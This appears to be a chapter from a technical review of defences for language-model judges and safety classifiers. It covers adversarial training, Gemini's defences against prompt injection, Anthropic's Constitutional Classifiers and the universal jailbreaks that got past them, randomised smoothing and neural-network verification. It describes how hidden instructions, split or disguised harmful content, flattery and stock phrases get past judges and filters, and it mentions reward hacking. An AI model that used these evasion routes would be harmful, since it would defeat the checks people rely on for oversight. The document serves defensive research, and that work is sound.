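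The separate attacker used 1,401 GPU-days in all, far less than the 6,600 or so that the nine rounds of adversarial training had added to the program's total. Most of those 6,600 went on finding attacks, which took 18 times as much compute as training the program to resist them. Defending against any one fixed attack took little compute, but the program did not learn the general idea of a ring from nine rounds of examples. Tseng and colleagues conclude that a full defence might be possible if varied attacks could be generated with less compute.

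Later work has not settled whether a different network architecture would help. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) mixed convolutional and transformer layers, which lowered the cyclic attack's measured success from 70.44% to 23.91%. However, they tested this on 24 existing games and did not train a new attacker. Tseng and colleagues' pure transformer lost only 2.5% of games to the original attacker at 512 search steps, but a retrained attacker later beat it 78% of the time at much greater search depth.

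A judge has a harder task than KataGo, because its training labels contain errors and its attacker can write any text. If nine rounds of training with perfect labels left one well-understood weakness open, a few rounds are unlikely to close every weakness in a judge. The win rates against KataGo don't predict how often attacks on a judge would succeed. A Go attacker can respond to the program after every move, while a content author often submits a single text, and few content authors could spend 1,401 GPU-days on an attack. Deeper search also protected KataGo against some attackers, whereas Zhao and colleagues found that extra reasoning and majority votes did not reliably protect judges from empty answers.

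### Gemini and injected instructions

In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) studied a closer parallel to the content-author attacker. Their attacker controls only material that a model reads for its user, such as an email, and hides hostile instructions in it. In the tests, Gemini held a conversation containing invented private data, such as a passport number, and then read the attacker's text. The attack succeeded only if Gemini called a function that sent the correct data to the attacker. A program can check this exactly, so the result does not depend on a grader's opinion. Each hostile text also had to work on conversations that the attacker had not seen.

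Shi and colleagues first tested eight defences that don't change the model's weights, using three automated searches for attacks. For each of the 24 combinations, they compared attacks developed against undefended Gemini 2.0 with attacks adapted to the defended system. The adapted attack did at least as well in 16 cases and worse in the other eight. An attacker who knows the defence can still use the old attack, so a tester who runs only the adapted search can also overestimate a defence. Shi and colleagues suspect that the defended model guided the search poorly while remaining just as vulnerable. Something similar may explain why Maloyan and Namiot's adaptive search did worse on Llama than their crudest fixed attack.

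For Gemini 2.5, Google DeepMind added adversarial fine-tuning:

1. The researchers generated varied conversations with different tools and kinds of private data.
2. They used their automated searches to find attacks that worked, then had a model produce thousands of variations.
3. For each successful attack they generated a response that ignored the hostile instruction and did what the user had asked. A classifier filtered out responses that still obeyed the attacker.
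4. They fine-tuned the model on these examples and added reinforcement learning on attacks.

Training included the email tool but not the calendar tool, so the calendar results show whether the training transfers to an unseen tool. The table gives the success of attacks on passport numbers. Each search for attacks was run from scratch against the newer model.

| Search for attacks | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
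|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search over ordinary language | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Rewriting guided by a critic model | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Search over random word-pieces | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The report gives the average reduction as about 47%, but its figures show a fall of 47 percentage points, from 89% to 42%. The average also understates what an attacker can achieve by choosing the most effective attack. On the calendar tool, the tree search still succeeded 94.6% of the time, and it found the best attack with half as many queries as on Gemini 2.0 (2,160 compared with 4,320). On that tool, the training blocked one kind of attack almost completely but barely affected another. The training helped more on the email tool, where the best attack's success rate fell by nearly half.

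Gemini 2.5 was also more capable than 2.0, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training. Shi and colleagues think this greater capability made attacks in ordinary language more effective. If so, the training helped more than the table suggests. They found no noticeable loss in general performance from the training.

In a static test of 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0, the attack success rate fell from 92% on the old model to 18% on the new one. The prompts used tools that were absent from the fine-tuning, so a developer might have taken the result as evidence of broad protection. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they would have overestimated the model's robustness if they had run only this test. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) also reports that adaptive testing defeated most of twelve published defences, including ones that relied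 on training.

The best protection came from combining training with a plain warning, placed after the untrusted text, not to reveal private information. With the warning, the tree search on the calendar tool succeeded 10.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% against Gemini 2.5. Most of the protection comes from the warning, which works partly because it forbids a specific action. The warning could interfere when a user wants to share private data.

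Developers can use the same kind of training to protect a judge against text that tells it what score to give. Equally effective instructions for a judge would be harder to find. A developer can forbid an assistant to send out a passport number, but a judge must sometimes give high scores. In Li, Xu and colleagues' tests of judges, the warning stopped no attacks on translation. A judge trained against hidden instructions is also still open to answers that win through flattery, invented citations or an empty opening phrase, because these contain no instruction for it to ignore.

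### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's classifiers are the closest of the three systems to a judge, because each is a language model, or a small addition to one, trained to decide whether text is harmful. They protect Claude against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give answers its developer has forbidden. Testers look especially for universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that work on most or all questions in a dangerous field.

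Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version. Its developers wrote a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, the "constitution", and had Claude generate training examples from it. They translated the examples and rewrote them in the style of known attacks. They then trained one classifier to check users' prompts and another to check Claude's answers. The method resembles Master-RM's use of fixed negative examples on a much larger scale, but the developers can generate new examples when they learn of a new attack.

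In a two-month trial of a prototype, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying to make it answer ten forbidden questions, and none found a universal jailbreak. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run. An improved version cut the success rate of 10,000 generated attacks from 86% to 4.4%. It added 23.7% to computing costs and raised refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points.

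A public test followed in February 2025, when 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get the system to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The system held for five days, but in the last two days of the test four people got answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged throughout, so this was a test of a fixed defence. Attackers also had unusually good feedback, because an automatic grader showed whether an answer was detailed enough.

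That grader was itself a language-model judge, so it could make grading errors, a problem Go does not have. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and a review found that 0.26% of all submissions should have had a different result. This is a small error rate for such work. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, a human audit found that judges of jailbreak attempts did no better than chance on average when attacks changed the kind of text they had to grade.

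*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses that further testing exposed. Attackers could divide harmful content into harmless-looking pieces, or have Claude disguise its answer so that it looked harmless without the question. The successor system therefore uses classifiers that assess the question and answer together. To reduce computation, a simpler first check screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. In the final version, the first check is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to Claude's internal activations. For suspicious exchanges, the system combines the probe's score with that of the larger classifier, which tends to make different mistakes.

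Cunningham and colleagues had people attack each version and counted a high-risk vulnerability when a single attack obtained sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight questions.

| Version | Attack attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Relative computing cost | Users' requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on prompt and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 100% | 0.073% |
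| Question and answer read together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 150% | 0.038% |
| With a cheap first check | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final version, with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The final version is clearly cheaper to run, and Anthropic estimates that it adds about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. The evidence on robustness is weaker because so few attacks succeeded. If the first and last versions were equally vulnerable, a result at least this favourable to the last one would occur about 15% of the time. The three newer versions together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, and a count that low would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. But this calculation treats attempts as independent, although one person may make thousands. The questions and rewards also changed between versions, which is one reason to fix them in advance in any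 long-term test.

The time needed to find a universal jailbreak also suggests that the repair made attacks harder. Testers found four against the first version, after 27 hours on average, and one against the second, after 100 hours. Nobody in the reward programme found one against the third, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. Testers found none in 1,736 hours of testing the final version.

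That record ended in February 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute reported that an automated attack had produced universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's deployed classifiers and against the input classifier for OpenAI's GPT-5. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) later tested the same attack on three Claude models with 25 harmful biology questions. Between 92% and 100% of the attempts evaded the latest deployed classifier, and the models lost less than 5% of their ability.

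Because this loss was small, the new attack also avoided a problem with two of the earlier attacks, which often produced poor answers even after getting past the classifiers. Those two had lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a test of advanced science from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. Cunningham and colleagues had warned that attackers would probably find ways to prevent this loss of quality. The later results show that thousands of hours of human testing can miss what an automated search finds. The repairs may still have been useful, since the new attack required a well-resourced attacker. According to Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, Anthropic still maintained in June 2026 that nobody had found a universal jailbreak of its newer Claude Mythos model.

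Across the industry, some models also take longer to break than they did, but they can still be broken. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the time needed to break some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months, although the UK institute's testers eventually broke every system they tried. General ability explained only about a tenth of the variation in resistance, and Davies attributes the improvement to deliberate work on defences.

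The same methods would probably protect a judge that grades answers less well than they have protected the classifiers. A jailbreak has to get past the classifier and still draw a useful answer from Claude, while an attack on a grading judge can succeed with a worthless answer. Anthropic can also watch for accounts that repeatedly trigger its classifiers. An examiner or leaderboard operator could do the same and limit submissions, but a model in training must send the judge a great many answers. A run on 30,000 questions with eight answers to each would produce 240,000 answers, more than the number of attempts in the final human test. Most of those answers would not be attacks, but reinforcement learning would make the model more likely to repeat any that happened to fool the judge.

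Some of the repairs would also need adapting. The probe reads the activations of the model that writes the answer. A developer has access to these during training, but not when a stranger submits an essay. Anthropic's classifiers improved when they read the question with the answer, whereas Zhao and colleagues made a judge of mathematical answers safer by hiding the question from it. In each case the right change depended on how the system failed, which the developers knew only because someone had attacked it.

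## Certifying a verdict by randomised smoothing

Attackers with better search methods eventually got past most of the trained defences described so far. Randomised smoothing can guarantee that no search will find an edit that reverses the verdict, as long as the attacker changes only a limited number of words. A smoothed judge evaluates many randomly altered copies of an answer and returns the majority verdict. If the majority is large enough, a short probability argument proves that no edit within that limit can reverse it.

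Randomised smoothing needs only the judge's verdicts, so a developer can apply it to a commercial model without seeing the weights. Proofs about the network itself require access to those weights.

### How a majority becomes a guarantee

Suppose that a judge accepts or rejects answers of $n$ tokens, the word-pieces that language models read. Random masking, one of the simplest forms of smoothing for text, has four steps:

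1. Pick $s$ of the $n$ positions at random, keep the tokens there and hide the rest behind a mask symbol.
2. Ask the judge for its verdict on this masked copy.
3. Repeat with new random positions, often 1,000 times or more, and take the majority verdict.
4. From the count of votes, calculate a lower bound $\underline{p}$ on the share of all possible masked copies that would receive this verdict.

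The last step accounts for sampling error, usually with a Clopper-Pearson interval, which gives a bound that holds with a chosen confidence, such as 95%.

Now suppose that an attacker substitutes $d$ tokens, and apply the same mask to the original and the edited answer. If the mask hides all the edited positions, the two copies are identical, and a judge that runs without random sampling gives them the same verdict. The verdicts can differ only if at least one edited token is visible, which happens with probability

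$$\Delta_d = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-d}{s}}{\binom{n}{s}}$$

The fraction is the share of masks that hide every edited position. At worst, every copy with a visible edit changes sides, so the majority's share falls by no more than $\Delta_d$. The smoothed verdict therefore cannot change if

$$\underline{p} - \Delta_d > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives a version of this proof, adapted from a 2020 result by Levine and Feizi on images. The argument holds regardless of which tokens the attacker changes, what replaces them or how long the attacker searched. It also works for scores. If a judge gives marks from 1 to 10, the average mark over all masked copies can move by at most $9\Delta_d$.

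### A 200-token answer

The table shows how large a majority is needed to certify a verdict against each number of substitutions when each copy keeps 20 tokens of a 200-token answer.

| Tokens substituted | Chance that at least one is visible | Share of copies the verdict must win |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | over 60% |
| 3 | 0.27 | over 77% |
| 5 | 0.41 | over 91% |
| 6 | 0.47 | over 97% |
| 7 | 0.53 | impossible |

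With seven substitutions, more than half the copies contain a visible edit, so even a unanimous vote cannot produce a certificate. For fewer substitutions, sampling error raises the number of votes needed. At 95% confidence with 1,000 samples, certifying five substitutions takes about 928 votes for the verdict, and certifying six takes about 982. With only 100 samples, a unanimous vote gives a lower bound of 97.0%, just short of the 97.3% needed for six substitutions.

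A developer can certify more edits by hiding more of the answer. Keeping 10 tokens raises the limit from six substitutions to 13, but the judge then has to give the same verdict on nearly all the altered copies, each of which shows only a twentieth of the text. Keeping 100 tokens makes it impossible to certify even one substitution. Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models* that a smoothed model performs poorly if the original model performs poorly on the altered copies. A few random words often reveal the topic of a news story but rarely reveal whether a proof is correct.

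### Insertions and deletions

Random masking covers only substitutions. If an attacker inserts one word near the beginning, every later word shifts by one position, and the original and altered texts no longer line up. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by deleting words at random and closing the gaps.

Suppose that smoothing deletes each word with probability $q$, and an attacker inserts $k$ words. With probability $q^k$, the deletions remove all the inserted words, and what remains is a random copy of the original answer. The verdict therefore keeps at least $q^k$ of its original share and cannot change if

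$$q^k \, \underline{p} > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

At a deletion rate of 90%, six insertions require a majority of over 94%, and seven are again impossible to certify.

AdaptDel deletes a larger share of longer texts, so about the same number of words usually remains. Because an insertion then changes the deletion rate slightly, Huang and colleagues derive a more complicated bound, which also covers deletions and substitutions. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, to classify texts with most of the words missing. Each text needed 1,000 samples for the verdict and 4,000 for the certificate. A variant, AdaptDel+, tunes the deletion rate separately for different ranges of text length. The certified radius in the table is the number of word edits that provably cannot change the classification, with wrong classifications counted as zero.

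| Task | Average words per text | Accuracy without smoothing | Accuracy with AdaptDel | Average radius, AdaptDel | Average radius, AdaptDel+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews, five levels of sentiment | 134 | 69.3% | 57.0% | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| IMDB film reviews, positive or negative | 231 | 93.5% | 88.0% | 2.86 | 2.77 |
| Unreliable news | 270 | 99.2% | 97.9% | 5.65 | 10.69 |
| Spam email | 228 | 98.0% | 97.7% | 6.25 | 12.35 |

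Huang and colleagues report that their certificates cover up to 30 orders of magnitude more texts than earlier ones. Each further edit multiplies the number of possible texts by roughly a million, so this increase adds only a few words to the radius. For spam, the average radius rose from about 5 words to 12.

The Yelp task is the closest to scoring answers from 1 to 5, as a judge might, and its results are the weakest. Smoothing lowered accuracy by 12 percentage points, and at least half of the reviews were misclassified or had a radius of zero. Spam is probably easier to detect because many separate words indicate it, so a random handful of words is usually enough.

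### Smoothing large language models

CluCERT applies smoothing to ChatGPT-3.5 through its public interface, using 1,000 samples per text. Wang and colleagues report average radii of 1.58 words for short sentences labelled by sentiment, 3.51 for news topics and 1.16 for school mathematics problems. Plain masking gave 1.24, 2.78 and 0.80 on the same tasks.

The improvement comes partly from making the copies read more naturally. CluCERT replaces each hidden word with a similar one and discards copies whose meaning differs too much from that of the main group. But the masking proof requires hidden words to have no effect on the copy. If the replacement is a synonym of the hidden word, an attacker who changes the word can also change its replacement.

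Wang and colleagues also multiply $\Delta_d$ by a factor between 0 and 1, which makes certificates easier to obtain. They estimate this factor by assuming that whether a copy shows an edited word is independent of the judge's verdict on that copy. In the 200-token example, a verdict with 90% of the votes would be certified against four substitutions under the strict rule and five with the estimated factor. The assumption is least likely to hold for the words that matter most to the verdict, which are the words a real attacker would look for. The radii also apply to a shortened text, containing only the words that a language model selects as important, and an edit to the full text could change that selection. So CluCERT's figures are better read as estimates of robustness than as guarantees.

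Many judges write a critique instead of a one-word verdict, which makes votes harder to count. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, use a second language model to sort each output into a class, such as harmful or harmless. If the second model errs at rate $\epsilon$ in both directions, and $q_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of outputs that it puts in the majority class, the true share is

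$$p = \frac{q_{\text{obs}} - \epsilon}{1 - 2\epsilon}$$

If the second model's errors are equally likely in both directions and its error rate is below one half, a majority in the observed votes implies at least as large a majority in the true ones. The certificate then holds even if the exact error rate is unknown. It can fail if one kind of error is more likely than the other. Suppose that 40% of outputs are harmless and the second model calls a fifth of the harmful ones harmless, but never makes the opposite mistake. It would count 52% as harmless and certify the wrong verdict. Text that has already misled one judge could plausibly cause such one-sided errors in another.

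Seferis and colleagues certified robustness only to changes in an image that accompanied the text, and left edits to the text for later work. They found that 100 samples gave about half the certified radius that 10,000 samples gave. On four A100 GPUs, 100 samples took 2.8 seconds and 1,000 took about 38 seconds.

### Certificates for judges and reward models

No published certificate appears to cover a judge that grades the quality of answers. The nearest examples cover safety judges. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) smooths a GPT-4o detector of harmful requests by replacing random tokens, and certifies its verdict against an average of 2.02 token substitutions anywhere in the request. For a detector based on Llama-3-8B, the paper certifies the verdict against 6.41 substitutions, but only within a padded region at the end.

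Chen and colleagues also explain why attack tests cannot replace this calculation. When they attacked randomly altered versions of three chat models with 20 added tokens, over 60% of the harmful requests still appeared to fail. Yet 20 tokens are enough to change what a request means, so a detector could hardly be that robust. They conclude that the randomness hindered the search, which missed many successful attacks. A certificate instead underestimates robustness, because it is calculated for the worst judge consistent with the observed votes, so the real limit lies somewhere between the two results.

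*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) certifies LLaVA-Guard, a safety classifier that reads a text and an image together. Each test input paired a text and an image that were harmless separately but harmful together. With 10,000 samples per input, the certificate for the classifier's decision to block covered an average of 3.07 added tokens combined with a small change to the image. For substitutions anywhere in the text, the average fell to 0.33 tokens, or 1.02 if the attacker could not change the image.

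These averages cover only the 100 of 400 inputs for which at least one method could certify something. The certificates also use a much lower threshold than a majority vote. Following Chen and colleagues, Delattre and colleagues have the smoothed classifier block an input if more than 0.0046% of its altered copies (about one in 22,000) look unsafe, which makes a decision to block easier to certify. A grading judge that rejected answers at the same threshold would fail many good ones, since almost any answer can look bad with the wrong words replaced.

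One certificate does exist for reward models, but it covers changes to the model instead of the answer. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, consider a variant of GRPO. Training makes an answer more likely if its reward is above the average for a group of answers to the same prompt and less likely if it is below. The difference from the average, $A_j$, is called the advantage, and reward hacking can begin when its sign is wrong. With a reward head $w$ that scores the internal state $h_j$, the smallest change to $w$ that can reverse the sign has size

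$$r_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j - \bar{h} \rVert_2}$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average state of the group. Suppose that two answers both have an advantage of 0.6, but their states lie at distances of 3 and 12 from the average. Their radii are 0.2 and 0.05, so a much smaller error in the reward head could reverse the update for the more unusual answer. Ono and colleagues multiply each update by $1 - \epsilon / r_j$. With $\epsilon = 0.04$, the ordinary answer keeps 80% of its influence and the unusual one keeps 20%.

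In tests on summarisation and instruction following, this reduced reward hacking and produced better models than competing methods in most settings. It is useful for limiting the influence of doubtful rewards, but if every reward head close to the current one overrates an answer, that answer gets a large radius and keeps most of its influence.

### An attacker who writes the whole answer

A certificate covers the texts within a few edits of one particular text. In image classification, that starting point is usually a genuine picture, and the attacker can make only small changes to it. A content-author attacker has no genuine version to change. The judge receives a finished text and computes the certificate around it:

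$$\forall z: \;\; \text{dist}(z, y^*) \le d \;\Rightarrow\; J(z) = J(y^*)$$

Here $y^*$ is the submitted answer and $J$ is the smoothed judge. This statement does not include the correct verdict, so if $y^*$ is a worthless answer that wins the vote, the certificate guarantees that its near neighbours will win too.

A developer who instead tried to certify a rejection around every bad answer would first need a smoothed judge that already rejects them all, because a rejection can be certified only around an answer that the judge rejects. *Position* (2025) makes the broader objection, in its full title, that certified robustness "Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security".

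Known attacks on judges also make changes far larger than the certified sizes. Li, Xu and colleagues attacked a commercial judge by adding long, irrelevant padding, and one of Tamber and colleagues' successful attacks on a reward model made 195 word swaps. The stock phrase that ruined Zhao and colleagues' training run was not an edited version of a real answer.

Even without a certificate, smoothing may make some attacks harder. If each copy keeps a tenth of the words, a planted ten-word instruction will almost never appear whole. An attacker who knows this could repeat the instruction or spread flattery throughout the answer, so that most copies contain some of it. As with any other defence, researchers would then need to test smoothing against adaptive attacks to learn whether it helps.

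A different kind of guarantee has no edit limit. *Same Facts, Different Decision* (2026) describes a gate for decision models such as Jev. The gate bases its output on the original record, entries from authorised sources and the question, and leaves out everything the attacker wrote, so no amount of hostile text can change the result. The proof assumes that the application labels every source correctly and that the model always gives the same output for the same input. Jev meets the second assumption only approximately. A grading judge can't use this method on the answer itself, because it has to read the answer to grade it.

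### When the verdict should change

A small edit can change the correct verdict. If the reference answer is 14 and a solution ends in 14, changing one digit of that 14 makes the solution wrong. Any certificate that covers this edit guarantees the same verdict on both versions, so the smoothed judge must be wrong about one of them. In the 200-token example, 90% of the copies hide that digit. If the judge accepts more than 60% of the copies of the correct solution, it provably accepts the wrong one too.

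The same problem affects CluCERT's result on school mathematics. The attacker edits the question and the certificate guarantees an unchanged answer, but an edit that changes the number of apples should usually change the answer. Delattre and colleagues likewise attribute their small radii partly to unsafe requests, where changing one or two tokens is often enough to switch the decision.

Judges already miss many small changes in meaning. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026), a language model compared original sentences with versions edited to claim more. It detected 24.1% of the edits that widened a claim's scope and only 8.8% of those that strengthened the claim. A judge with this weakness could receive good certificates because it ignores differences it ought to penalise. Hiding most of the words would probably make this weakness worse.

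For other edits, a developer wants the verdict to stay the same. *Adversarial Cues in Decision Models Used as Judges* (2026) reports a case in which adding one punctuation mark to a wrong answer changed Jev's verdict from incorrect to correct. Jev should have rejected both versions, since the final answer was the same in each. When the request listed its contents in a different order, Jev did reject both.

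Smoothing can't separate these cases because it counts edits regardless of their meaning. The inserted punctuation mark and the changed digit each count as one edit. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that edit distance is only a "syntactic surrogate" for whether the meaning stays the same. A better specification would cover only the edits that leave the correct verdict unchanged, but for most texts nobody can define those edits mathematically.

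### Where edits really are limited

Some systems do limit edits. An examiner might let candidates correct up to five words after submitting an answer, and a program could enforce the limit by comparing the two versions. If the first version was honest and had a certified verdict, no permitted correction could change its grade, even if it improved the answer. Smoothing suits spam filtering better, because changing a few words rarely turns spam into a legitimate email. Even there, the guarantee covers only small changes to an existing message, and a spammer can always write a new one.

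Certificates are also useful against accidental errors, such as typos or mistakes in scanned handwriting, which usually affect a small part of the text and aren't chosen to deceive the judge. Zhou and colleagues developed certificates against random changes like these. Their certificates need no extra runs of the model for each text.

Computing time limits the other uses. A contest with 300 entries could manage the roughly 500 seconds per input that Delattre and colleagues report on one H100 graphics processor, which comes to about 42 hours. At the same speed, certifying the 240,000 answers from a moderate reinforcement-learning run would take almost 1,400 processor-days. Their faster version, at 44 seconds per input, would still take about 120 processor-days and certify fewer edits. Each certificate also has a small chance of being wrong because of unlucky sampling. At the 95% confidence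 that Huang and colleagues and Wang and colleagues use, up to 12,000 of those 240,000 certificates could be invalid. A developer can demand higher confidence, but that requires more samples or smaller radii.

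## Proving bounds on a network's output

A verifier with access to the judge's weights can calculate bounds on the network's output over a whole set of inputs. Unlike randomised smoothing, this involves no sampling error and doesn't hide most of the answer from the judge. But the calculation becomes slower and less precise as networks grow, and today's verifiers can only handle networks much smaller than most judges.

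To prove that the output of a network $f$ has a property $\varphi$ for every input in a set $S$, verifiers usually look for a counterexample:

$$\exists z \in S: \;\; \neg\,\varphi(f(z))$$

Showing that no counterexample exists proves the property $\varphi$. If a judge answers with the single word YES or NO, the network first gives each word a numerical score, and $\varphi$ could require NO to have the higher score. Proving this for every answer in a set of wrong answers would prove that the judge rejects them all.

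A verifier is sound if it never reports a proof of a false property. It is complete if, given enough time, it always finds either a proof or a counterexample. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) explain in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that many fast verifiers are sound but incomplete, so they sometimes return "unknown" for a true property. A developer can tolerate some unknowns, but an unsound verifier could approve a judge that attackers can fool.

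### Bounds on a two-unit network

Many networks are built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Consider a network with two of them:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \qquad 0 \le x_1, x_2 \le 1$$

This is the distance between the two inputs, so its true maximum is 1.

Interval bound propagation, the simplest method, carries a lower and an upper bound on each value through the network, layer by layer. Both differences lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU outputs something between 0 and 1, and the sum lies between 0 and 2. The upper bound of 2 is sound but loose, because the sum could reach 2 only if both ReLUs output 1 at once, which would require each input to be larger than the other. The method doesn't rule this out because it treats the two outputs as independent. It therefore couldn't prove that $f$ never exceeds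 1.5 and would return "unknown".

Branch and bound splits the inputs into cases and bounds each one separately. If $x_1 \ge x_2$, the second ReLU outputs 0 and the first outputs at most 1, so the sum is at most 1. The same bound holds if $x_2 \ge x_1$, so the two cases together give the true maximum. In a larger network, the verifier splits on whether a ReLU's input is positive or negative, and keeps splitting any case it can't settle. With $n$ undecided ReLUs, there may be $2^n$ cases.

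ACAS Xu, a standard test from aviation, uses networks of 300 ReLUs that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each ReLU can be on or off, so in principle there are about $2 \times 10^{90}$ cases to check, although good bounds let a verifier rule out most of them in large groups. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that early attempts at these problems took between seconds and days, and some never finished. The competition now allows 116 seconds for each problem.

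Tighter bounds reduce the need for splitting. CROWN, a widely used method, encloses each ReLU between straight lines that are functions of the original inputs. If a ReLU's input $t$ lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, then

$$\text{ReLU}(t) \le \frac{u\,(t - l)}{u - l}$$

In the example, $l = -1$ and $u = 1$, so the right-hand side is $(t + 1)/2$. Adding the two upper lines gives

$$\frac{x_1 - x_2 + 1}{2} + \frac{x_2 - x_1 + 1}{2} = 1$$

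The inputs cancel, and CROWN finds the exact maximum without splitting. Linear bounds are rarely exact in deeper networks, but interval bounds get worse much faster as depth increases. Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced some of CROWN's bounds with intervals in networks that recognise handwritten digits. This changed the output bounds by up to 5.6 in a four-layer network and up to 792 in a six-layer one.

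### Why the cost grows

Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so every known method that always gives an answer can take time exponential in the network's size. Language models mostly use smooth functions instead of ReLU, and Vorobyov and Ilyushin consider verification at least as hard for these.

One of the competition's benchmarks shows why verification is hard by turning logic puzzles called 3-SAT into networks. A puzzle is a list of clauses, each requiring at least one of three statements to be true, and the task is to decide whether all the clauses can hold together. A single ReLU can check a clause. If true is 1 and false is 0, $\text{ReLU}(1 - a - b - c)$ is 0 when at least one statement is true and 1 when all three are false. Other units reject inputs strictly between 0 and 1. The network can then produce a particular output only if the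 puzzle has a solution, so a verifier that was always fast could quickly solve any 3-SAT puzzle, which nobody knows how to do. The theorem is about the worst case, however, and a trained judge might be easier to verify than a network built from a puzzle.

Memory is a more immediate limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested a network with 4,096 input units and one hidden layer of 262,144 units. Its weights take up about 4 GB, but bounding the output for a batch of 2,048 inputs took 26.8 GB. Splitting the work between two graphics processors halved the memory needed on each.

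### The largest networks so far

The annual verification competition gives a good picture of what these tools can do. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports that eight teams entered that year. Thirteen tools competed in 2026. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. Vibecheck, which two researchers built with Anthropic's Claude in two months, came second with 3,108.

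These success rates don't carry over to arbitrary networks, because benchmark designers often simplify a network so that the tools can process it. Verifiers also have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and one early prototype gave 955 such answers. Most verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, while computers round their results, so a network can behave slightly differently from the one in the proof. The organisers hope eventually to require tools to produce proofs of their results.

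The table compares some of the networks that researchers have tried to verify with two judges.

| Network | Parameters | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers, 2026 competition | About 4,000 | Same class throughout a box of sentence embeddings |
| Vision transformers, 2026 competition | 68,000 to 76,000 | Same class if every pixel value changes by up to 1/255 |
| GPT-2 | 124 million | Same next word-piece after tiny changes to the embeddings |
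| VGG16, 2026 competition | 138 million | Same class if between one pixel and all of them change |
| Master-RM-7B | 7 billion | No known proof |
| Llama 3.3, used as a judge | 70 billion | No known proof |

Parameter count alone is a poor measure of how hard a network is to verify, because difficulty also depends on how much of the input can change. Some of the 18 benchmark problems for VGG16, an image classifier, let only one pixel change, so the verifier has a very small set of inputs to cover. Another benchmark has image generators with up to 68 million parameters but only five varying inputs. An attacker who writes a whole answer can vary every word of it, so a verifier for a language-model judge would have to cover a much larger set.

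*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) certified that GPT-2's choice of next token would not change for 45 of 50 inputs when considering only the 20 most likely candidates, and for 20 of 50 when considering the whole vocabulary. The certificates only cover changes that move each embedding by at most 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token. Any real edit to the text is larger than that, so they cover no text except the original. They are also not strict proofs, because part of the error bound is an estimate from samples, doubled for safety. Attacks found no counterexample in 450 tests on GPT-2 and a smaller model.

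Zhang and colleagues tested a 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2, but only for whether the attention in its second layer stayed on the same token. They certified this in 41.1% of cases, although attacks failed to shift the attention in 90.9%. Verification took about 45 minutes per input.

Useful judges are much larger than GPT-2. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, Biskupski and Kleber (2026) tested 37 general-purpose models as judges of harmful, sensitive or false content. Of those with 8 billion parameters or fewer, only the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 was accurate enough to pass the first round. That model has more than 50 times as many parameters as GPT-2, and the largest open model they tested has more than 500 times as many as GPT-2.

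### Attention, long inputs and written reasoning

Nearly all language-model judges are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to determine how much each word-piece draws on the others. Zhouxing Shi and colleagues extended linear bounds to transformers in 2020, and Gregory Bonaert and colleagues published another transformer verifier in 2021, but attention is still the main obstacle to proving bounds.

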